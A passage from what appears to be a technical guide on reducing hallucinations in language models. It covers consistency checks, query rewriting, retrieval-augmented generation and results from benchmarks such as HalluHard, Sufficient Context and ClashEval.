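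Checking a model's answer does not always improve it. In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) asked three models based on Qwen3 to turn 13 written specifications into class diagrams, which chart a program's parts and how they relate. Adding rules against common errors to the original prompt raised the average score by 4.0 percentage points. Having a model then check the diagram code against the reasoning behind it gave no consistent further gain. The test was small, but it suggests trying better initial instructions before adding a second pass.

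Their study also gives a reason to repeat such tests after changing models. DeepSeek-R1's most common errors were mismatches between its reasoning and the diagram code, so comparing the two might catch them. In a smaller sample from the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most common errors were departures from the written requirements. That comparison would miss these errors, because the reasoning and the code would contain the same mistake.

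### Comparing several answers

Repeated sampling can help diagnose errors and also screen answers before users see them. If a model picks a birthday at random, two samples will agree only once in 365 tries on average, so comparing them will usually expose the guess. If the model has learned a false date and gives it 95% of the time, both samples will contain that date about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), and it will usually pass the check. Even five samples would all agree on the false date 77% of the time.

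Kalai and colleagues included such a consistency check in their SimpleQA experiment. The model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether the two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise it abstained. The table shows the shares of right and wrong answers before and after the check, for questions with no stated scoring rule. The last four columns give the net score at a penalty of 1. Numbers marked ≈ are derived from the published scores and could be off by about a point because of rounding.

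| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score: question alone | Penalty stated | Consistency check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | ≈28% → ≈9% | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | ≈44% → ≈14% | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | ≈47% → ≈15% | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | ≈30% → ≈20% | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, but only about a third of Claude's. One possible reason is that Claude already abstained on about a third of the questions without the check, so fewer of its remaining errors may have been unstable guesses. In most of the errors the check missed, the model gave the same false answer twice, and more samples would catch only some of these.

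The check also removed right answers, from 3% of the questions for Claude to 13% for Grok. Gemini lost right answers to about 10% of the questions and avoided wrong answers to about 19%, so the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The threshold is lower for the other three models. But a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank every model lower with the check than without it, which is the incentive problem that Kalai and colleagues set out to demonstrate.

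Stating the penalty and checking for consistency worked better together than either did alone. The consistency check also improved scores at penalties of 3 and 9. When errors carried no penalty, abstaining was pointless, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead, which raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points. The second sample was mainly useful for showing when to abstain.

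A consistency check takes three requests instead of one. The whole experiment cost $2,779, or roughly three cents per question for each model and version of the instructions. That would be trivial for a medical query but perhaps too much for a free chatbot with millions of users. A developer could save money by running the check only on questions where an error would be serious.

Short answers are easy to compare, but two long texts can agree on most points and differ on one. SelfCheckGPT, introduced by Potsawee Manakul and colleagues in 2023, therefore generates several versions of a text and checks whether the others support each sentence in the first. A sentence without that support is suspect. Cherif's test of small models showed that agreement is still a weak signal in some models.

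### Rewriting the question

Sometimes the user's wording causes the error. *No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model counted eight integers in a range because the question left the lower limit unclear. When a rewritten question stated both limits, the model correctly counted nine.

Cho and colleagues at JPMorgan tested five kinds of automatic rewriting with GPT-4o, applying each to every question in 16 sets. Average accuracy was 68.1% without rewriting and 68.2% with either paraphrasing or simplifying. Resolving vague references lowered it to 66.1%, defining technical terms to 65.8%, and adding detail to 61.9%.

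Accuracy changed more on some benchmarks than the averages show. Adding detail lowered accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 73.5% to 55.3%, but raised it slightly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Simplifying raised accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but lowered it on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects.

Cho and colleagues propose QueryBandits, a system that chooses a rewrite for each question. It uses a bandit algorithm, which tries several options and gradually favours those that have worked well. Software first records 17 yes-or-no features of the question, such as whether it needs specialist knowledge. The algorithm then picks a rewrite, and GPT-4o answers the rewritten question. The algorithm learns from a score based mainly on a language model's comparison of that answer with the known one. The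 best version reached 76.6% accuracy, 8.5 percentage points higher than without rewriting.

Better matching of rewrites to questions may not explain the whole gain. Picking the best fixed option (including no rewriting) for each of the 16 sets in hindsight would give an average of 69.0%. An algorithm that ignores the features of individual questions shouldn't do much better than that, yet one scored 75.6%, so some other difference between the adaptive and fixed tests probably contributed. The finding that no fixed rewrite helps much is safer to act on because it doesn't depend on this comparison.

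QueryBandits also needs questions with known answers to learn from. A company that already has thousands of graded support questions could train it on those. For other companies, it may be simpler to fix the few kinds of ambiguous question that cause most of the errors, or to have the assistant ask customers what they meant, than to collect the training data.

### Expert roles and short answers

Many prompts begin by giving the model a role, such as "You are an experienced physician". This can change the tone and vocabulary of an answer, but it adds no medical knowledge. Mingqian Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models and found that adding a role did not improve accuracy. Some roles helped on particular questions, but the researchers found no reliable way to choose the right role in advance.

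Asking for short answers can do more damage. Giskard, a Paris-based AI testing company, studied this with Phare, a benchmark that includes questions in English, French and Spanish (first results in Dora, 2025, *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*). The researchers varied the system prompt to test whether asking for concise answers changed the results (*Phare*, 2025). Mashable reported that with short-answer instructions, "hallucination resistance" fell from 84% to 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 74% to 63% for GPT-4o. Gemini's failures therefore more than doubled, from 16% to 36%, an increase of 20 percentage points that Giskard described as a 20% fall in resistance.

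According to GovTech, Giskard's explanation is that a short answer may not leave room to acknowledge and correct a false claim. For example, if a user asks why Einstein failed mathematics at school, a model that must be brief may supply a reason instead of explaining that he didn't fail. Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because "He didn't" is shorter than any invented reason. Perhaps models treat a request for brevity as a request to answer the question as asked.

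Brevity can still reduce the number of false statements in other settings, since a two-sentence biography has fewer dates to get wrong than a two-page one. Brevity is riskiest when the question contains an error, so a prompt for short answers that improves a summarising tool may harm a support assistant whose customers often misremember their warranty terms. If that assistant must be brief, the developer could ask for one or two sentences but tell the model to correct any false assumption first. Phare's results don't show whether this works, so the developer would need to run the false-premise questions from the test set with and without the added instruction.

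## Answering from an external knowledge base

Retrieval can supply facts that the model never learned. It also makes updates easier, because a company can replace an outdated manual in an afternoon, while changing the facts stored in a model takes more training. But the developer has to build and maintain a search system, which can fail even when the model works well.

### From documents to a cited answer

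The developer first chooses the documents. The pump manufacturer could give its support assistant only the current manuals and warranty terms, or everything on its servers. The assistant could answer more questions with the larger collection, but that collection would probably include last year's terms as well as this year's. It is usually safer to start with a small set of authoritative documents and add others to cover the questions the assistant fails to answer. The developer also cleans the collection by deleting duplicates, menus and page headers, turning tables and scanned pages into readable text, and recording each document's date, product and version.

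Software then splits the documents into passages, since a whole manual covers too many subjects for a search to match it to one question. Short passages match narrow questions closely but may lose the heading that names the pump, while long ones keep the heading but mix subjects and take up more of the context. A reasonable first setting to test is passages of a few hundred words, cut at headings, with the product's name repeated at the top of each. Overlapping neighbouring passages by a sentence or two makes a cut less likely to separate a rule from its exception.

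There are two common ways to index the passages. The first, a keyword index, lists which passages contain each word. The search scores each passage by adding up the weights of the words it shares with the question, with rare words given more weight. If *n* of *N* passages contain a word, a simple weight is ln(N/n). BM25, a widely used formula, also adjusts for repeated words and passage length. Keyword search is good at finding part numbers, names and error codes, but it misses passages that express the same idea in different words.

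The other index uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, that a neural network computes from a text. Training makes the lists similar for texts with similar meanings. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *q* and *p*:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q · p is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and |q| is the length of *q*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If a question had the embedding (3, 4) and a passage had (4, 3), the similarity would be (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, out of a maximum of 1. Embeddings can match "guaranteed" with "repair or replace free of charge", but two product names that differ by one digit may have nearly the same embedding.

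Suppose a customer asks, "How long is the P200 guaranteed?" The collection has 1,000 passages, of which 10 contain "P200", 20 contain "guaranteed" and 100 contain "long", so the words' weights are about 4.6, 3.9 and 2.3. The search ignores "how", "is" and "the" because they are too common. The table shows four of the passages, with invented values for the embedding similarity and for the reranker, a model that checks the search results.

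| Passage | Keyword score | Embedding similarity | Reranker score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "P200: we repair or replace faulty units free for three years." | 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| B. "P300: guaranteed for five years." | 3.9 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| C. "P200: how long to run it without a rest: eight hours." | 6.9 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| D. "Customers can return unused products within 30 days." | 0 | 0.61 | 0.03 |

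Only A answers the question, but neither search ranks it first. Keyword search ranks C first because it shares two words with the question, and embedding search ranks B first because it is about the guarantee on a different pump. An assistant that received only B might well tell the customer "five years". Taking the top two passages from each search gives A, B and C, so the assistant receives the passage it needs. Developers call this combination hybrid search, and they use it because the two methods tend to miss different passages.

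The reranker then processes the question together with each candidate and scores how well the passage answers it. It can give B a low score because B concerns the wrong pump. The embedding index compares texts more crudely because it computes each passage's embedding before anyone asks the question. Running the reranker on every passage for every question would be slow, so it usually scores only the best few dozen results. A small collection may not need a reranker.

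Next, the developer decides how many passages to put in the context. With only one, a single ranking mistake leaves the answer out of the context. With 20, the answer is more likely to be there, but so are misleading passages like B, and each request costs more. Five passages of 300 words add roughly 2,000 tokens. The instructions normally tell the model to answer from the passages and to abstain if they don't contain the answer. This suits questions about warranty terms, but a general assistant could fall back on its memory instead if it marks those statements as unsourced.

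Finally, the model cites a passage after each claim, for example "The P200 is covered for three years (passage A)". Software can easily check that the model received a passage A, which catches invented sources. Checking that passage A supports the claim takes a person or another model, and answers are sometimes wrong even when the right passage is in the context.

### The first retrieval systems

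Patrick Lewis and colleagues at Facebook coined the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in 2020. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, indexed them by embeddings, and trained a search component together with a text generator of about 400 million parameters. Human raters judged this system's output more factual than that of the same generator without retrieval in 43% of cases, and less factual in 7%.

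They also showed that replacing the documents could update the system without retraining. They asked it who held 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with a 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong year's copy, it got 12% or fewer right, so an outdated collection can sharply reduce accuracy.

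In 2021, Kurt Shuster and colleagues, also at Facebook, applied retrieval to conversation. Human judges found that it cut the share of replies containing hallucinations by more than 60%. Both projects trained the generator to use the passages. Current models can use passages simply placed in their context, so a developer can add retrieval to a commercial model without access to its weights.

### Documents, graphs and the live web

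A fixed document collection suits a company that knows which sources are authoritative. The company controls what goes in, can keep private documents private, and can repeat a test on the same passages. But someone must keep the documents current, and the assistant has no source for questions they don't cover.

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as "P200 – warranty term – three years". Software turns the question into a query and gets back an exact value, so it is less likely to confuse the P200 with the P300. Graphs are also better for questions about the whole collection, such as which pumps have a warranty longer than three years. A passage search would have to find every relevant passage, while a graph query checks every record. But someone must first extract the facts from the documents, and an extraction mistake looks as authoritative as a correct entry.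 Conditions such as "unless used with salt water" are also awkward to store as simple links. The manufacturer could keep warranty terms in a graph or an ordinary database and leave repair instructions as documents.

Live web search covers far more subjects and can find pages published the same day. However, the developer doesn't control the quality of the pages, and the results change from day to day, so a test may not be repeatable unless the software saves the pages it used.

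The simplest systems search once, with the user's question as the query. An agent searches, reads the results and decides whether to search again. This helps when the second query depends on the first result. A customer might ask whether the warranty covers salt-water damage to a pump bought in Lyon. The agent could first find which terms apply in France and then look up their exclusions. Each extra search takes time and money, and may bring in a misleading page. Agents can search a private collection as well as the web, so a developer can choose the collection and the search method separately.

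### How HalluHard judges cited claims

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures how much web search helps on difficult questions. The benchmark, released in February 2026, starts from 950 seed questions: 250 each about law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. Half of the research questions are based on papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half on papers with more than 1,000. The programming questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

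Each conversation has three turns. The tested model answers the seed question and then two follow-up questions. A second language model, playing the user, writes each follow-up after reading the conversation so far. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source in the text for factual claims.

For law, research and medicine, the judge splits each answer into single claims with their citations and checks up to five of them. It searches the web and, if it doesn't find enough evidence, searches again, up to five times. It can open full web pages and PDFs, then keeps roughly the 1,500 most relevant words. SAFE, the earlier checker, read only the short extracts shown in search results, which may omit the sentence or table needed to check a claim.

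The judge decides separately whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. In one example, a model cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA but said the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the benchmark's questions must have answers that don't change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

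Programming answers rarely cite sources, so a different judge reads each answer as a whole. It looks for installation commands, imports and function calls that refer to something that doesn't exist. If it finds even one invented function, it counts the entire answer as a hallucination. The averages across the four fields therefore combine the share of hallucinated claims in three fields with the share of programming answers that contain a hallucination.

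To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent around ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten answers about research. The table compares three automatic judges with the labels the students agreed on.

| Comparison | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
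| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |

HalluHard's judge agreed best with the students on whether sources supported the claims, and it cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model. The sample is small, so the figures in the last column have margins of error of about 6 or 7 points and the ranking is uncertain. The students also checked no legal, medical or programming answers. A judge that disagrees with people on one claim in eight can still detect a fall from 84% to 30%, but it is poor at distinguishing two models a few points apart.

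### What web search changed

Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without web search, using each company's default settings. Search cut the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2-thinking from 53.8% to 38.2%. Moving from Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.5 without search lowered the rate by about 20 points, less than adding search to Opus did. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking date from late 2025 and have newer successors, so the results are a better guide to where search helps than to how often current assistants err.

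| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking: no search → search | Claude Opus 4.5: no search → search |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

The largest gains were in research and medicine, where both models did worst without search. Questions in these fields require details from particular papers and guidelines, which a model is unlikely to have memorised accurately. Opus improved by more than 50 points in both.

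In programming, web search halved GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate but raised Opus's by 3.3 points. That increase may be due to chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points with 600 answers in each condition. More than half of the increase came from Elixir, the least common of the four languages, where the rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0%. The rate rose by 2 points in Python and didn't change in R. GPT-5.2-thinking improved in all four languages, so the web evidently contains documentation that can prevent these errors. Perhaps Opus searched less often when writing code, or made less use of what it found.

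GPT-5.2-thinking's rise of 2.1 points in law is also within the margin of error. Reasoning before answering helped that model more than searching did. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions was 46.4% with reasoning turned off and 28.8% with a small amount of reasoning, although more reasoning did not reliably lower it further. One possible explanation is that many legal questions require applying well-known rules to a new situation. The model would already know the rule in those cases, and finding it on a web page would not help the model apply it.

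The overall rates are high partly because the standard is strict. A true statement counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't fully support it, or if the citation gives the wrong year. Asking for citations also favours models with search, because they can copy the title of a page they have just found, while a model without search must reconstruct the reference from memory. Some of the improvement therefore comes from better references, and users would not notice that part in an assistant that never cites anything.

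### Missing sources and unsupported claims

Fan and colleagues found that, for the research questions, search reduced GPT-5.2-thinking's missing or wrongly described sources from 28.1% of claims to 6.4%, but unsupported content only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus, missing or wrongly described sources fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%.

These categories overlap because a claim with an invented source usually lacks support too. Subtracting the rate of missing sources from the total hallucination rate leaves the share of claims whose cited source is real but doesn't support them. The table marks these derived figures with ≈.

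| Model, research questions | Source missing or wrong | Real source, claim unsupported | Real source, claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | ≈47% | ≈25% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | ≈46% | ≈47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | ≈45% | ≈16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | ≈23% | ≈70% |

With search, almost half of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims still cited a real paper or page that didn't support them. Users may find these errors harder to catch than invented references, because the link works and the title looks relevant. When Opus cited a real source, the source supported the claim about three-quarters of the time, compared with about half the time for GPT-5.2-thinking.

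Fan and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the kinds of source each model used. Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT cited more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model may therefore have access to a paper's title and summary but not to the detail it attributes to the paper. A developer who runs retrieval over a company's own documents can avoid this problem by converting PDFs to text before indexing them.

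### Obscure facts and repeated errors

In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about invented things, such as a nonexistent artwork, and real but obscure ones, such as a painting from a local gallery or a paper with fewer than 50 citations. Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that obscure items leave some trace in the training data, which encourages models to guess but is too little for them to guess correctly.

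The models that Omar and colleagues tested were less cautious about invented medical details, but that study embedded the details in patient cases, whereas Fan and colleagues asked about the invented item directly. The obscure items matter more than the invented ones to a developer deciding whether to add retrieval, because a document could answer questions about the obscure items.

Errors can also carry over from one turn to the next. In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Without search, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn research references in later turns, or about 20%. GPT-5.2-thinking repeated about 13%, and Opus about 4%. The false reference stays in the context, where the model may treat it like any other information. It might help to search again for each new question, or to remove citations that fail a check before the next turn.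 In programming, hallucination rates fell in later turns, apparently because the conversations narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

### Search on easier questions

On simple questions, search removes most of the remaining errors. Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 without search got about 49% right. The settings may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain the 46-point gap. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are thought to be wrong, which leaves little room for further improvement.

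OpenAI tested GPT-5-thinking on longer answers, with browsing on and off. It used two sets of questions from LongFact, a collection of open-ended prompts released with SAFE, and a third set from the FActScore biographies. Without browsing, the hallucination rates were 1.1% and 1.4% on the LongFact sets and 3.7% on the biographies, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With browsing, they were 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. In a biography with 40 claims, the improvement from 3.7% to 1.0% would reduce the average number of false claims from about 1.5 to 0.4.

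HalluHard's rates with search are dozens of times higher than these, although its models are slightly newer. Much of the gap must come from the questions and the standard of proof. The LongFact topics are well documented online, so a model has often learned the facts already and a search easily confirms them. HalluHard's questions are about details that may appear in only one document, and the model has to cite that document correctly. A company can expect results nearer to HalluHard's if its customers ask about obscure details in a manual, and nearer to OpenAI's if they ask about famous people.

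Search may also reduce the differences between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports scores from FACTS, a Google benchmark in which models answer one set of questions from memory and another with web search.

| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

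The best and worst of the three models are 46 points apart when answering from memory but only 11 points apart with search. The two columns use different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how much search helped any one model. Claude's low score from memory may also reflect its tendency to abstain. Still, the narrower gap suggests that a model's memory matters less once it can look things up. A developer who plans to use retrieval should compare candidate models with search running, because the model that remembers the most may not be the best at finding and reading a source.

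## Why answers still go wrong when sources are supplied

The search for sources may miss the right passage or return passages that lack a necessary fact. Even with a good passage, the model may misread it or answer from what it learned in training instead. If the source itself is wrong, a model that reads it correctly will repeat the error.

Suppose the support assistant's search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the model reads that passage correctly 95% of the time. Out of 100 questions, 85.5 get a right answer from the passage and 4.5 get a wrong one. For the other 10, the model doesn't have the right passage. If it guesses and is right 20% of the time, it adds 2 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 12.5% of all answers are wrong. If it abstains, only 4.5% of the questions get a wrong answer, but 10% go unanswered. Guessing is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than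 a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

Whether the model guesses or abstains also affects which repair to make next. If the search found the right passage 95% of the time, a model that guesses would give wrong answers to 8.75% of questions instead of 12.5%. A model that abstains would give wrong answers to 4.75%, slightly more than before, because it would answer more questions and misread a few of the new passages. Its main improvement would be leaving only 5% of questions unanswered.

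A developer who has saved the context behind each answer can usually tell which failure occurred.

| Failure | What the saved context and answer show | Repairs to try |
|---|---|---|
| Search misses the passage | The answer is in the collection but not in the context | Hybrid search, a reranker, a better query |
| Passages are insufficient | The context covers the subject but lacks a fact that the model supplied | Search again for the missing fact, or abstain |
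| Model misreads the passage | The context has the answer, but the model contradicts it or adds to it | Fewer passages, a check of each claim |
| Memory overrides the passage | The model gives the same wrong answer with and without the passage | An instruction to use only the sources |
| Source is wrong | The answer matches the passage | Correct or remove the source |

### When the search misses the passage

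When a search misses the right passage, the failure is obvious if the assistant abstains, but less so if the search returns something similar. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI research tools for lawyers and found several such cases. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated concept with a similar name.

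A system sometimes has to reason about a question before it can search for the right sources. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, the legal research tool Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the issue was negligence. A system could avoid this by having the model identify the issue before writing the search query.

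Follow-up questions cause a similar problem, because a question like "And for the larger one?" contains almost nothing to search for. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that in LexRAG, a 2025 test of legal conversations, the best system's recall (the share of relevant material it found) was only 33%. The usual fix is to have a model rewrite the follow-up as a complete question, such as "How long is the P300's warranty?", before searching. To check whether this works, the developer can mark the passage that answers each test question and count how often that passage is included in the model's context.

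### When the passages are relevant but insufficient

A passage can be on the right subject without answering the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 the "Page Not Found" error code is named after. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one explaining that a mistyped address can cause the error is relevant but insufficient.

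*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it contains all the information necessary for a definitive answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a system can check for sufficiency without knowing the right answer, but the check won't catch a false source. For example, a page claiming that the 404 error was named after a room at CERN would be sufficient to answer where the name came from, even though the story is a myth.

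Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label contexts as sufficient or insufficient, after finding that its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They applied it to 452 questions from FreshQA, which come with hand-picked web pages, and 500 each from Musique and HotPotQA, which often require combining several facts. The context was sufficient for 77% of the FreshQA questions but about 45% of the Musique and HotPotQA questions.

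Supplying documents made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o changed little, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since documents make more questions answerable, but the models also answered many questions when the documents were insufficient. The researchers suggest that any context at all may raise a model's confidence. A passage about the wrong pump could do this by giving the model a plausible number it previously lacked.

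Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of insufficient context, because the first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only questions with insufficient passages, and those questions may be harder.

The table shows results for the 115 examples that people labelled, of which 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not.

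| Model | Sufficient context: right / wrong / abstained | Insufficient context: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% / 14% / 2% | 10% / 40% / 50% |
| GPT-4o | 83% / 13% / 5% | 23% / 15% / 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% / 3% / 11% | 10% / 37% / 54% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% / 25% / 3% | 10% / 35% / 56% |

Claude gave the fewest wrong answers when the passages were sufficient, but it still answered wrongly more than a third of the time when they were insufficient. Because there were so few questions, the margins of error are as large as 14 points. All four models date from 2024 and are now outdated, so the results are better evidence of how these errors arise than of how often they occur today.

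The simplest fix is to abstain whenever the context is insufficient, but this loses correct answers. On the larger question sets, the leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context. Sometimes their training data had supplied the answer or the missing part of it, and sometimes they guessed correctly on yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence. A simple statistical model used these two inputs to predict whether the answer was a hallucination, and the system abstained if the risk was above a threshold that the developer could set. When Gemini answered about 70% of the HotPotQA questions, the share of its answers that were correct was over 5 percentage points higher with this method than with confidence alone. The method made no difference for Gemma on Musique, where the model was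 rarely right.

An attempt to train a small model to abstain failed. The researchers took 2,000 training examples for Mistral 7B and replaced the answers to 400 that had insufficient context with "I don't know". On Musique, the trained model abstained on 2.2% of questions, down from 11.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

Searching again is better than abstaining if the missing fact is somewhere in the collection. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that does this. One model drafts an answer, and another compares the question, the draft and the passages and lists what is missing. The system then searches for the missing items and repeats the check. Asked which of the two most-watched television finales was longer, it can first find the programmes and then search for their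 running times.

The product answered 90.1% of 824 such questions correctly when it had to choose among four document collections. Google tested its own system and compared the full system with a standard one, so the result doesn't show how much the sufficiency check contributed. The accuracy figure also doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions in the remaining 9.9%.

### When the model misreads a good passage

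A model can still make mistakes when the supplied sources contain everything it needs. It may take a number from the wrong row of a table, miss an exception or combine two facts incorrectly. It may also answer correctly and then add details that the sources don't support. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (Jia, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about when the Eiffel Tower was completed. The passage gives the year, 1889, but the model adds the length of construction and the number of rivets, which the passage doesn't mention. The paper attributes such additions to training that rewards matching a reference answer but barely penalises anything extra.

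Extra passages make misreading more likely. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested models with one document containing the right answer, and GPT-4o got 94.1% of questions right and Claude Opus 93.9%. With four related documents added, GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly, to 92.2%, but Claude's fell to 84.3%. A developer who retrieves more passages to raise the chance of including the right one should therefore check that additional misreadings don't cancel the gain.

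Another fix is to have a second model check each claim against the passages and remove unsupported ones. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a detector that needs less computation and identifies signs of unsupported text in the model's internal activity. On answers from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it reached 83% accuracy, averaged over supported and unsupported answers, against 73% for a detector that prompted a model to judge. However, companies selling commercial models generally don't provide access to the internal activity it needs, and this result comes from a very old model.

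### When memory and documents disagree

A supplied document may contradict what the model learned in training. The model should follow the document if it is correct and, ideally, keep its own answer if the document is wrong. Wu and colleagues tested both cases with 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. They first asked each question without a document to see what the model would answer from training. Then they supplied the document, either unchanged or with a false answer substituted. For the numerical questions, the false values ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times the true value.

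The table shows how often each model followed the document or kept its original answer. In the remaining cases, it gave some third answer.

| Model | Only memory right: followed document / kept memory | Only document right: followed document / kept memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% / 59% | 90% / 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% / 44% | 88% / 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% / 39% | 86% / 7% |
| GPT-4o | 61% / 33% | 90% / 4% |
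| GPT-3.5 | 63% / 24% | 84% / 6% |
| Llama 3 | 53% / 21% | 79% / 4% |

The models tested were good at accepting corrections from documents but much worse at rejecting false information. GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer in favor of a false one in the document 61% of the time, about twice as often as Claude Opus. The test contained far more false documents than a normal collection would, and all the models date from 2024.

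Models accepted small errors more often than large ones. GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine in agitated adults was 20 mg, while the original document gave 30 mg. When the researchers changed the document to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg. When they changed it to 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. A model would probably also accept a plausible error such as a warranty of five years instead of three.

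Models also followed the document less when they were more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues used this finding to build a correction for models whose token probabilities are available. The system answers with and without the document, ranks each answer's probability against those of other answers produced the same way, and keeps the higher-ranked answer. For GPT-4o, this cut the share of cases in which a false document replaced a correct answer from memory from about 61% to 21%. But the share in which the model kept a wrong answer despite a correct document rose from about 4% to 17%. The correction therefore helps only if false documents that contradict a correct memory are at least a third as common as correct documents that contradict a wrong one. It would probably make the pump company's results worse, since the company's manuals are mostly right and the model has little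 information about its products.

When a supplied document contradicts a model's training data, the model often can't distinguish an error in the document from a change in the world since training. LLRX describes how OpenAI's o3 applied the Chevron doctrine, a rule about how courts treat government agencies' readings of the law, in a law school exam. The US Supreme Court had overturned the doctrine in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended. If its context had included a current document, o3 would have done better to rely on that than on its training data. Showing the date of each passage gives the model information it can use to choose between the two.

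### What source-only instructions achieve

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with three versions of an instruction to answer from supplied passages. The strict version told it not to use prior knowledge, the standard version told it to use the passages, and the loose version told it to consider them but use reasonable judgment. GPT-4 followed the passages less under the loose version, especially when it was confident in its own answer.

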